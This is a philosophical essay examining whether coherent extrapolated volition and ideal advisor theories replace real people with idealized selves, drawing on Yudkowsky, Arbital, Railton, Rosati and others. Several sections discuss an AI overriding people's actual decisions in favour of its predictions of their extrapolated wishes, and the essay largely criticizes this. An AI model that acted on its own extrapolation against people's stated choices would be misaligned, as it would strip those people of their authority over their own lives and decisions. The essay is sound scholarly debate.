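# Does Idealizing People's Values Replace the People? Objections to Extrapolated Volition

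## What extrapolation is meant to do, and what it would mean to replace someone

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they were better informed, reasoned better and had come closer to their own ideals, and then act on those wishes where those wishes agree. He argued against two simpler goals, doing what people ask for and obeying a short list of moral principles picked by the programmers. Philosophers had long discussed an idea similar to CEV about individuals, that a person's good is whatever a fully informed and rational version of that person would want for them.

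Both ideas promise to improve on people's actual wishes without drawing on anyone else's values. Critics reply that the improved person is a different being, so there are no grounds for treating that being's wishes as representing anyone alive. The strength of this objection depends on how the person is improved and what critics mean by "a different being."

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it's in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his decision, and uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A follows his request without helping him get the diamond.

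Yudkowsky describes Fred's mistake in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond, and named A only because he guessed the diamond was there. And if he had known the facts, he would have named B. All four lead to the same answer here, but they can lead to different answers when a choice changes the person who makes it. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, observed in *Methods of Ethics* that some conduct alters people's desires so that they come to prefer their lesser good, and that a man may live to his death as a "contented pig" and never regret it. Satisfaction afterwards is therefore weak evidence that someone got what was good for him, so the descriptions that start from what Fred wants now and add a fact he lacks are safer.

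The Fred who knows about box B is so close to the real Fred that people skip the intermediate step and just say that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence (AI), and asks him the harder question of what the code of a safe AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and views on moral questions that he cannot yet frame. Several equally possible courses of that education would produce Freds who write different programs, and Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognize any of them. Still, today's Fred has relevant wishes. For example, he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

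Somewhere between the box and the program, correcting Fred may turn into making somebody else.

### The clauses of CEV

Yudkowsky described the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity as a whole, in what he called poetic terms, as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster ...".

"Knew more" covers cases like the diamond, where the extrapolation supplies missing facts and leaves the wish alone. "Thought faster" covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week of thought, see a simple way to do it and prefer that. Yudkowsky extends this clause to thinking smarter, even with extra neurons, so it already allows changes to the mind itself as well as to what the mind has considered. He grants that such changes add "distance", his measure of how hard it would be to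 explain the extrapolated wish to the present person.

"Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people have but would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the rest is rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow hatred altogether. If his hatred were reduced, he would repudiate the plan and be horrified at having made it, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The extrapolation here weakens one of Fred's desires because another condemns it, which is more than correcting a mistake of fact.

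"Had grown up farther together" means the extrapolation should model people changing in one another's company. A person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently from one who lived among others, and Yudkowsky expects social life to help make people nicer.

The rest of the sentence concerns agreement and procedure. The AI acts where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, and leaves options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. Agreement depends on how strong preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and self-contradictory preference of 60%. How people want their wishes extrapolated also counts. The programmers write only an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for extrapolating. That procedure may replace itself with whatever humanity turns out to want, which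 might not be an AI of this kind.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* is a later restatement on an online reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed. It reduces the changes to an individual to three: knowing more, considering more arguments, and knowing themselves better, with some added self-control. It also warns that CEV is far too difficult a target for the first advanced AI.

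The objection that extrapolation replaces the person is weak when "knew more" only means knowing what is in a box. It is much stronger against the clauses that change how a person thinks, what motivates them and who influences them.

### The older idea in philosophy

Sidgwick's way round the contented pig was to fix the moment of judgement. On the definition he considered, a man's future good is what he would desire now, if he could foresee everything that would follow from each course open to him. Muehlhauser and his co-author crazy88, in a post on the forum LessWrong that compares CEV with this tradition, set later definitions beside it:

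- John Rawls, in 1971, identified a person's good with the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what living out each plan would be like.
- John Harsanyi, in 1982, defined a person's rational wants as the preferences they would have with all the relevant information, the most careful reasoning possible and a state of mind suited to rational choice.
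- Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, took a person's good to be what their fully informed and rational self would want their actual self to want.

Philosophers call these full information accounts, or ideal advisor theories, the name that Connie Rosati gave them in 1995.

Railton's version uses two people where the others use one. He takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes about means and ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's situation. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because that can differ from what is good for A. For example, if A wants to see a film, he needs to look up the session times, but A+ already knows them and has no wish to look them up. If A's good were whatever A+ wants for himself, looking up the times would not be good for A.

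His example is a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead, even knowing how distasteful Lonnie would find them.

By making A+ an advisor, Railton concedes to the critics that A+ differs enough from A that what A+ wants for himself is no guide to what A needs. Railton can accept this because, on his account, the wants of A+ do not make anything good for A. Facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances do that, and Lonnie-Plus reliably identifies what they imply. Railton compares the case with radioactive decay. An ideally informed physicist may assign a probability of one fifth to some event, but the laws of physics make the probability one fifth, whatever the physicist thinks. If Lonnie-Plus is a kind of instrument for detecting what is good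 for Lonnie, it matters less whether he is Lonnie, since a good doctor would recommend the same drink.

However, Railton acknowledges in a footnote that, just as an instrument can disturb what it measures, giving a person all that information and ability may change his psychology "in ways that alter the phenomenon we wish to observe". He thinks this calls for caution but does not justify scepticism. That seems right for thirst, since Lonnie would still wish to feel better however much he learned about milk. It is less clear for questions such as what to do with one's life, where learning more may change the wish itself.

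### How the improved person comes about, and what he is for

The terms "idealization" and "extrapolation" are often used interchangeably, but crazy88 and Muehlhauser distinguish them. Idealizing Fred means describing him as he would be with certain excellent properties, such as knowing every logical truth or thinking infinitely fast, without explaining how he acquired them. Extrapolating Fred means starting with him as he is and working out what he would become and want after specified changes, such as five years of schooling. An extrapolated Fred need not be ideal in any respect. CEV uses extrapolation, while Railton builds A+ mainly by idealization.

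Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) can argue that an extrapolated self does not replace the actual person because it develops from that person. This history is not enough to rule out replacement, because Sidgwick's pig also developed in steps from a man who might have been something better.

In a comment beneath the post, Yudkowsky doubts that either word fully describes the process. He starts with a model that predicts how a person decides. The AI then separates what the person ultimately values from what he believes, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the decision again. If a man is about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water, the result is that he wants water. Nobody has to live through an education in a case like this, so there is hardly a successor who could replace him. But the process requires separating values cleanly from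 beliefs, and Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of a human being to be messy.

Theories also differ in what they use the improved person for. An ideal advisor theory usually defines what it is for something to be good for someone, so one clear counterexample can refute it. crazy88 and Muehlhauser treat CEV, applied to one individual, as a method for finding out what is good for that individual with reasonable but imperfect accuracy. Such a method can be worth using even if it is occasionally wrong. On this view, some objections that would refute Railton's theory would be only minor problems for Yudkowsky's proposal.

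That defence covers less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky's approach also includes a theory. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* identifies what a person means by "right" with the result of extrapolating that person's present way of making decisions. This definition is as open to counterexamples as any other. The method also needs a justification for acting, which a theory does not, because an AI running CEV would act on what it found. A philosopher can accept Railton's account of Lonnie's good without doing anything to Lonnie.

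### Three charges

"Replacement" can stand for three complaints, and people who make one of them often slide into another.

The identity charge is that the idealized self is not the same person. Yudkowsky's extreme example is a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and then decodes the waving of the leaves. Calling this process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" would not make the result Fred's volition. Critics suspect that giving Fred vastly more knowledge and intelligence differs only in degree from replacing him with the plant.

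According to the values charge, the person survives but the resulting values are not theirs. Arbital discusses a pill that makes whoever takes it think that murdering children is right. The pill does not make murder right, and on most views of identity the person who took it still exists, with values that their earlier self would loathe. Rosati raised a related objection to ideal advisors. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An advisor who has stopped caring about those things may give advice that is excellent for someone else but not for that person.

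The authority charge is that the idealized self has no standing to speak for the actual person, whoever that self is and whatever it values. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this for dealings between humans. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. But Yudkowsky's reasons for this rule are that people extrapolate one another badly and enjoy running other people's lives. Neither reason would apply to a sufficiently accurate and disinterested AI. Someone who fully accepts the authority charge thinks that Fred's refusal counts even against a helper who is never wrong.

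Philosophers also use "authority" for the question of whether a person has any reason to heed their idealized self. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, attributes to Rosati the argument that full information accounts tie a person to her current motivations, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies by counting those ideals among her motivations. Zhuang (2025) argues that, for things a person wants for their own sake, Railton's account either has trouble giving the individual a reason or is circular. This difficulty doesn't show up in Lonnie's case, because clear liquids serve an end he already has.

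Each charge can hold without the other two. Suppose Anna owns an orchard, wants above all to provide for her grandchildren, and has an offer from a buyer. If her brother wants exactly what she wants for them and holds a power of attorney she signed, the person deciding is not Anna, but he shares her values and may act for her. Suppose instead that Anna signs a paper leaving the decision to herself in a year, and by then she cares only about money. If people can bind themselves this way, the woman who sells is Anna and has Anna's permission, but her values are not those of the Anna who signed. Finally, suppose Anna does not change, and a friend correctly predicts that she will read the surveyor's report tonight and decide to sell for her grandchildren's sake. The Anna who decides tonight will be the same woman with the same values, but the friend still has no right to sell the orchard this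 afternoon.

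## The case that an extrapolated self still speaks for the person

### Correcting ordinary errors

Defenders of CEV point out that people extrapolate each other's wishes every day. In one of Arbital's examples, someone asks a friend to bring orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds only lemonade and brings that, guessing that the person would have asked for it if they had seen what was there. If there were orange juice but it was poisonous, bringing it would not help the person. A helper who refuses to extrapolate is still choosing to act on any mistakes in the request.

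Haste and self-deception can distort a request as badly as missing facts can. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization. Someone who wants green shoes outlawed, and believes they have good intentions, might change their mind on seeing how much bitterness toward people who wear them was behind it. In all these cases the correction relies on something the person already wants, such as the thirsty friend's wish not to drink poison or the campaigner's wish not to act out of spite.

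Yudkowsky also argues that obeying someone literally can amount to killing them. He imagines giving Fred a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway once Fred, offended, orders it to stop arguing. He sees little moral difference between murdering Fred this way and murdering him with a bullet. This is a good reason for a powerful helper to refuse a fatal wish, but a weaker reason for it to do what a wiser Fred would have wished for instead, because refusing is enough to keep Fred alive.

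Fred's plan to kill Steve out of hatred is less like an everyday mistake. Yudkowsky suggests that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would treat Fred's horror after losing his hatred just as they treat his regret after opening the wrong box. But a predictable change of heart isn't enough. Someone who took the pill that makes murder seem right might predictably regret the murders they had failed to commit, and nobody would call that a correction. Fred's case is different because he already condemns his hatred and hopes to outgrow it. So the argument from ordinary error supports only changes that fit people's present wishes, including their wishes about what sort of people to become.

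Some critics distrust extrapolation because they expect other people's deeper wishes to be nasty. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who imagines a nasty outcome and recoils is using a human ability to judge, and that he wants the extrapolation to rely on this ability. He thinks most people have some yearning to be better, but admits this is only a hunch.

### The argument from moral growth

People often notice mistakes of fact or temper within days, but a society's moral mistakes can go unnoticed for centuries. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what would have happened if Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with a fixed version of the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery.

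The code would probably have stayed fixed. They observe that Gandhi would not knowingly take a pill that made him want to kill people, because when he decides whether to take it, he doesn't want people killed. They expect most minds that can rewrite themselves to protect their goals for the same reason. A mind that began by accepting slavery would therefore have no motive to stop accepting it.

People today may be in the same position as Archimedes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that a later civilization might regard compulsory schooling as child abuse, or letting children leave school at 18. Yudkowsky's list of practices that may one day horrify us includes keeping chimpanzees in cages. He wants an AI to discover such horrors early, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

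Yudkowsky also objects that a fixed list of principles would leave out much of what people value. Suppose human values were a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, with a term for each of hundreds of human drives. Programmers who give an AI ten principles supply, at best, rough copies of the first ten terms. The AI then ignores the remaining terms, and if liberty is among them, it may protect people from harm by taking away their freedom. Yudkowsky doesn't think human minds really run on a formula like this, and uses it only as an illustration.

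Letting an AI's values drift is no solution either. As Bostrom and Yudkowsky put it, the Greeks could not have improved their ethics by rolling dice, because most random changes to a moral code would be foolish. Predicting what people will believe in a thousand years also doesn't work well. Arbital notes that the AI would itself influence those beliefs, and that without the AI, people might by then have ruined their minds trying to modify them. The Greeks would need a test that separates moral progress from mere change. Arbital counts a change as progress if it comes from one of the three improvements it allows an extrapolation to make.

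On that test, a Greek slaveholder's extrapolated self rejects slavery only if he accepted it because he held false beliefs, hadn't heard certain arguments or didn't know his own motives. In that case, the rejection corrects his view by his own standards. Otherwise, a rejection doesn't represent him, though modern readers may welcome it because they agree with it. We can't tell which is true from the later abolition of slavery, because the people who abolished it had grown up differently from him.

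The argument works better against freezing values than for extrapolating them. People can also avoid freezing their values by making decisions themselves and revising them as they learn. Defenders of CEV need the extra premise that somebody will give a very powerful AI a lasting goal, so that the people alive at the time cannot leave the matter to their descendants.

An advantage of extrapolation is that people who disagree about morality might still agree on the procedure. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to programming an AI with the other's figure or a compromise, but they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. However, the physicists are trying to measure the same thing, and Arbital concedes that different people may not be asking the same moral question.

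### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky accepts that an extrapolation can be too remote or too uncertain to act on. He proposed three measures of this, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

Distance takes in how firm the steps were that led to a wish, as well as how hard the wish would be to explain:

- Ground zero is the person's actual decision, such as Fred's request for box A.
- A short-distance wish is one that the person would readily agree with after an explanation, such as Fred's wish for box B.
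- A medium-distance wish would take long education and argument to explain, but would then seem obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of his plan to kill Steve here.
- A long-distance wish is one that the present person finds incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous.

Spread measures how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. For example, a person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, because the outcome depends on quantum events, unknown facts or a calculation too hard to do. Including people's wish to be better can increase spread, since one undecided question about what kind of person to be may affect thousands of later choices. It can also reduce spread, as when someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

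Muddle measures self-contradiction. A person is muddled about bananas if they would reject a banana given to them tomorrow but would complain if they didn't get one. Fred would be muddled about the boxes if he refused to consider that he might be wrong, refused to discuss what should happen in that case, and was still indignant when he found box A empty.

The measures affect what the AI may do. Wishes count as coherent when many people strongly agree, their wishes on the matter have little spread or muddle, and there is no strong opposition. If spread and muddle are too high, the AI leaves the problem pending and either calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky says that if humanity's wishes as a whole are too chaotic, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". He accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent and rejects any procedure that forces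 an answer.

He would let the AI make a limited search before giving up, looking only for coherence. It could try extrapolating to different distances and try one alternative order of steps. He has some reason to expect the search to succeed. Many disagreements rest on different guesses about facts, so better knowledge would remove them. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because each side's wishes oppose the other's, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up.

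Checking for spread and muddle guards against poor forecasts and contradictory wishes, but not against replacing the person. If the AI imagined Fred replaced by somebody with simple and settled tastes, the result might be predictable and free of contradiction. Only the measure of distance compares the result with the person the AI started from, and at medium distance even that comparison is doubtful. The person who finds the wish "obvious in retrospect" has already been through the education, and critics doubt that this person can speak for their earlier self.

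### Why a warning should carry further than a command

Yudkowsky's most important use of distance is to limit what a remote self can make an AI do. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. More generally, he wants distance and spread to weaken instructions to "do this" much faster than instructions to "don't do that".

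He reasons that preventing one narrow set of outcomes leaves people free to choose among the rest, so it requires less agreement, and the warning may come from more distant selves. But steering humanity into one narrow set rules out almost everything else, so it requires more agreement and more predictable wishes.

The consequences of error also support this rule. If the forecast is wrong, people who kept their cheesecakes have lost very little, while people who filled their lives with cheesecake have given up much of what they care about. The rule also offers some protection if the distant selves are not really us, because a stranger who could only warn us would do less damage than one who could give us orders.

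The agreement an instruction needs depends on how much of the future it leaves open, so rewording a command as a prohibition doesn't lower the requirement. A ban on every life without cheesecake would need as much agreement as a command to eat cheesecake. But even a narrow ban can be intrusive. If distant selves were horrified by schools, for example, their warning could change every childhood for reasons living parents might never understand.

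Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky realized that he had confused designing the initial dynamic with describing a "Nice Place to Live", an arrangement under which people might enjoy living once CEV was running. He decided that the rules linking coherence to influence belonged mainly to the Nice Place to Live, and could appear in the initial dynamic only if they didn't make it too hard to change. He worried that a procedure requiring compromise at every step would never let people escape the programmers' first design. In his view, a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the procedure completely.

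This weakens the defence considerably. The initial dynamic chooses its own successor, and that choice could shape the future more than any later decision. It is also a positive choice of one particular thing, the kind of choice that the cheesecake rule restricts most. If the rule applies only after the successor is running, a remote self is least restrained when it has the most influence. Yudkowsky still insists that the AI must not force an answer, and elsewhere in the essay he describes an acceptable initial dynamic in which long-distance selves can veto medium-distance wishes. He also considers letting a person inspect the result and switch the AI off. But he no longer requires the initial dynamic to apply a stricter standard to a remote self's commands than to its warnings.

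He accepted this drawback because a safeguard that extrapolated people can remove gives little protection against them, and one they can't remove makes one of the programmers' own opinions permanent. The example of Archimedes is a warning against that. Defenders of CEV can expect extrapolated humanity to choose the cheesecake rule for itself, but that reassures only people who already believe that extrapolated humanity speaks for actual people.

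### A first procedure and emergency help

Yudkowsky also defends CEV by limiting what he asks of it. He guessed that people would want it to give civilization "emergency first aid" rather than decide their futures for them. It would look for an action that is good enough across the range of things humanity might want, rather than the best one. He hoped this would give people breathing space to grow up.

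This kind of help needs less precision. An approximate extrapolation might establish with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposal under a perfect extrapolation. Yudkowsky thinks this might be enough to design the successor, even if the AI couldn't predict any individual well. He thinks agreement is most likely where the need is most obvious. The hunter-gatherer Fred already objects to a solar system full of paperclips, so an AI that prevents this relies very little on extrapolating his values.

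Yudkowsky admits that an action chosen this way may not match any individual's best decision. He also denies that CEV has moral authority. He would feel no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with its output, although he thinks it silly to argue against one's own extrapolated volition. A paramedic treating an unconscious stranger claims about as much, presuming that the stranger wants to live without claiming to know what the stranger would think after fifty years of study.

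But the paramedic does not also choose who will run the hospital, whereas the initial dynamic chooses its own successor, which could be a legislature, a constitution or something nobody has thought of. The argument from first aid supports the urgent measures better than this open-ended power.

Yudkowsky expects people to take control eventually by direct voting. The extrapolation already gives some weight to a person's immediate decision, but can override it if it predicts that their future self would be horrified by it. As people become wiser, their decisions should conflict less often with their extrapolated wishes, until a direct vote could settle what their volition is. He sees no need for a special rule to hand over control, because the change would follow from the way the extrapolation works.

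That plan is reassuring if people come to agree with the extrapolation by learning what it predicted they would learn. It is less reassuring for someone who learns a great deal and still disagrees. If the AI judges whether people are ready to vote by how closely their decisions match their extrapolated wishes, it would treat lasting disagreement as immaturity, and the people it claims to represent couldn't overrule the extrapolation until they agreed with it.

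### What changed in Arbital's version

Arbital's restatement gives CEV a different role. It recommends that people first build a more limited AI to carry out particular tasks and get humanity out of immediate danger. CEV would come after that emergency, as a second AI's target, which everyone could agree on in advance. Arbital describes CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence that people know how to align with a very complicated goal, whereas Yudkowsky's essay asked for a good enough result.

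The Arbital page no longer mentions distance, spread, muddle or the switch to direct voting. Its extrapolated people know everything the AI knows and can consider all the arguments at the AI's speed. Many of their wishes would be long-distance on Yudkowsky's earlier scale, but Arbital does not discount them for being hard to explain. It still limits the AI to matters on which most extrapolated people would predictably agree. For instance, the AI should stop people from being turned into paperclips but leave them to choose their own pizza toppings.

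Arbital also treats contradictory preferences more gently. It describes someone choosing a pizza who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. An AI could still help this person by offering all three at once, by working out which they would enjoy most, or by making sure that the pizza is safe and letting them choose. It could also ask what they would want after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer depended heavily on how the AI explained this, it should go back to one of the simpler kinds of help. That last rule falls back on the person as they actually are when the extrapolation becomes unreliable, much as the older measures were meant to.

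The pages also differ on what it would mean to find no coherent wishes at all. In 2004 Yudkowsky allowed that humanity might not want anything in the relevant sense. Arbital takes total incoherence as a sign that the programmers have probably defined extrapolation badly and should rethink it. This is plausible, since nearly everyone wants to avoid being killed. But it gives programmers a reason to keep revising the procedure until it finds agreement, and Arbital warns that a project that needed a dozen attempts would probably end up with one whose flaws were merely hidden.

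In 2004, Yudkowsky treated the result of extrapolation as lacking moral authority. Someone who accepts the definition of "right" on Arbital's companion page about moral theory can't do that, although they can still doubt that an AI has calculated the result correctly. Yudkowsky's confidence in anyone's ability to build CEV seems to have fallen since then. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, he wrote that building it probably wasn't a good thing for humans of present intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to think.

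### What the defence needs at long distance

The everyday examples work because the person can check the correction. Fred can open box B and see the diamond, and the friend who wanted juice can turn down the lemonade. People can't check a wish this way if they can't understand it.

Arbital's moral theory suggests how such a wish might still answer a person's own question. Suppose a superintelligence tells someone how many grains of sand they would believe were on a beach if they knew everything it knew and could think very quickly. They would learn how many grains there are, however strange their better-informed self might be. The present person already knows what counting is, and the extrapolated person only does it better. If "what is right?" works the same way, even a very different extrapolated self could answer the question the present person is asking.

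For that to hold, a person's present way of judging must determine an answer before the extrapolation begins, just as the rules of counting determine a total before anyone counts. The changes made during extrapolation must also help the person find that answer without changing the question. An education that gave Fred new concerns might instead lead him to an excellent answer to a different question.

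Success at short distance is only limited evidence that these conditions hold. An AI could be right about thousands of boxes and refrigerators by supplying facts and leaving people's wishes alone, and still be bad at predicting people whose wishes had changed. Yudkowsky was willing to hand the world to a volition he couldn't understand only if he could understand the reason for doing so. He would leave the decision to medium-distance selves, who could presumably see further than he could. Present people would trust those selves, who might in turn trust the long-distance ones. But a series of small changes, each approved by the person the last one produced, could lead someone to values they would have rejected at the start. A chain of approvals is therefore not enough, and defenders of CEV have to give today's Fred a reason he can understand to believe that the last self is still answering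 his question.

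## The case that the idealized self is somebody else

Learning what it would be like to live as a monk, a parent or a comedian may change a person much more than learning what is in a box, and critics of ideal advisors base their case on this difference. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gave a version of the argument that several later philosophers have tried to answer.

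### What an advisor has to become

Rosati begins with a familiar thought. People who are choosing between two careers, or deciding whether to have children, often feel that they could choose well if they knew what each life would be like to live. She calls the position they would like to be in a "birds-eye point of view". One individual would occupy it, but it would take in everything that individual would see and feel as the person leading each of the possible lives. An ideal advisor needs this point of view. Her argument that such an advisor may have no authority runs in five steps:

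1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about. If her idealized self wants something for her, that news must have some pull on her, even if the thing itself doesn't attract her.
2. To know what is good for her, the idealized self must fully appreciate every life open to her, in feeling as well as in fact.
3. Nobody can fully appreciate some of those lives without particular emotional capacities and traits of character.
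4. Idealization therefore gives the idealized self capacities and traits that the actual person lacks, and these affect what the idealized self cares about.
5. The idealized self may then want things for her on grounds that mean nothing to her, and the news of those wishes may have no pull on her.

Norlin illustrates the argument with a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her idealized advisor must be able to empathize with them, and will probably want her to be gentler. But the woman herself lacks that empathy. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order the chocolate pie.

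*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle, 1999) shows why it is hard for defenders to stop before the fourth step by allowing only modest corrections. A man wants a wrench only because he wrongly thinks it will do the job, so his wish needs correcting. Cathy would love a cat but wrongly thinks she is allergic, so the wishes she would have without false beliefs must count too. Dave is lonely, and it has never occurred to him that a cat would be good company, so the wishes he would have with more information must count as well. A woman believes friends who say opera would enrich her life, but feels no wish to go until she has heard some. Finally, a man is too impatient to appreciate being a parent, but would find it immensely rewarding if he were more patient.

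Correcting the man with the wrench only requires changing a belief, but correcting the impatient man requires changing his character, even though each correction looks like a small extension of the one before. Noggle then asks which character traits are the correct ones. If he became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might leave philosophy for business school. A theorist would already need to know what makes a life go well to call one of these changes a correction, and that is what the theory was supposed to explain.

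An idealized self may have little in common with the person it is meant to advise. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose idealized self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. The idealized self's wish to work on a hard problem is very weak evidence of what would be a good life for the labourer.

### Which steps a defender can reject

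Rosati's argument starts from a form of internalism, the view that nothing can be good for a person who is incapable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for internalism and concludes that none works. If he is right, warmer friendships could be good for the tactless woman even if she can't care about them.

Philosophers in general can respond that way, but doing so creates a problem for anyone who defines a person's good by her idealized wishes. Noggle points out that such theories were attractive because they kept a person's good from being alien to her. A theorist who gives up that connection could just write a list of good things and apply it to everybody. CEV would lose a similar advantage, since it is also meant to rely only on people's own values.

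Yudkowsky's own remarks suggest that the third step is a better place to object. In a comment on the post by crazy88 and Muehlhauser, he says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him heroin because it can predict this. He would prefer the extrapolation to judge each possible future by his current values, including his current views on acquiring and satisfying new desires. An AI could then predict that a man would love heroin, or opera, without building an advisor who loves either.

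This reply keeps the advisor close to the actual person, but it makes opera harder to defend. The woman who has never heard opera has no taste for it, and her current values don't include one. To her, opera and heroin are both things she would want a great deal if she tried them. Her wish for a richer life may favour opera, and her fear of addiction certainly counts against heroin. When she has no such wishes about a change, the AI can't tell from her current values whether the change would be an education or a corruption. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his reply moves the difficulty into the task of working out her volition.

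Norlin suggests another fallback, which is to limit "full information" to what the person herself is capable of knowing. Rosati objects to an advisor who knows everything about a person's options, but might accept one whom the person could become without new mental abilities. However, a powerful AI would know far more than any human could take in, and the proposal was attractive partly because people would benefit from that knowledge.

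### An advisor with no character of its own

In her second argument, Rosati argues that an ideal advisor is impossible. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy to imagine, because trying one flavour doesn't change the taster. Norlin contrasts this with her example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life requires a certain sort of person to appreciate it. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own, and so no basis for preferring either.

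Norlin doesn't think Rosati proves this. He thinks she shows only that trying to imagine the advisor leads to vexing problems. Noggle suggests that the advisor might follow whichever preferences are strongest after it has considered the options from every point of view. But that would favour whichever possible character had the strongest wishes, and a fanatic's wishes are often stronger than a sensible person's.

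crazy88 and Muehlhauser avoid the chameleon by replacing the single advisor with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person who had developed along different paths, and let them vote and bargain. No member would need to appreciate every life. They concede that a member may therefore misjudge how valuable some aspect of its own life is, since it can't compare that life with all the others. In their view, whether this is fatal depends on whether the members know enough between them to produce a "Nice Place to Live" anyway. The parliament answers the charge that the advisor is impossible. It doesn't answer the charge that the advisor is a stranger, because the actual person would now be taking advice from an assembly of strangers.

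Both of Rosati's arguments suggest that people value as they do partly because of their limits. Murphy (1999) attributes the same idea to David Sobel, another critic of full information, who says that idealization removes limits that help shape our capacity to value. For example, a mother is devoted to her own children partly because she can know only a few people well. An advisor who knew every child on Earth equally vividly might find her devotion arbitrary.

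Murphy also compares the dispute with one about John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin and others asked why an agreement among imaginary people should bind real ones. A hypothetical agreement can show that a rule is reasonable, but nobody has actually promised to keep it. The wishes of an idealized self may similarly give a person something to think about without committing her to anything.

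### Loeb and the effects of information

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) begins with cases that make full information seem attractive. A thirsty man no longer wants what is in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it after learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher thinking of becoming a lifeguard loses some enthusiasm after learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case, the new wish seems better than the old one, apparently because of the new information.

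Rosati asks what a person would have to be like to absorb all the information. Loeb's cases raise the prior question of why information improves a wish when it does. As with Fred's diamond, the information in these cases shows that the wish would not serve an aim the person already had.

Information can also change wishes without serving any such aim. Suppose a surgeon's daughter learns so many accurate details about the inside of the human body that she can no longer bear to be kissed. She hasn't found out that kissing is bad for her, and most people would say she has lost something. A theory that accepts every change full information would cause has to count her disgust as an improvement.

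Even if the idealized self were certainly the same person as the actual one, a defender of idealization would still have to say which of its new wishes are corrections and which are side effects. The case of the surgeon's daughter raises this problem even though she is still herself, with her memory and most of her character intact.

### Galaxy Joe

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, thinks that a person with full information would be more like a god than an ordinary person. Philosophers often write as if an ordinary person could become fully informed through some study and a few changes of perspective. Carlsmith instead imagines a version of himself with a perfectly efficient brain the size of a galaxy, which he calls "galaxy Joe".

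Galaxy Joe shows the actual Joe his ideal world, where complex patterns of light bounce off microscopic, mirror-like machines, computing something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, but he says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no.

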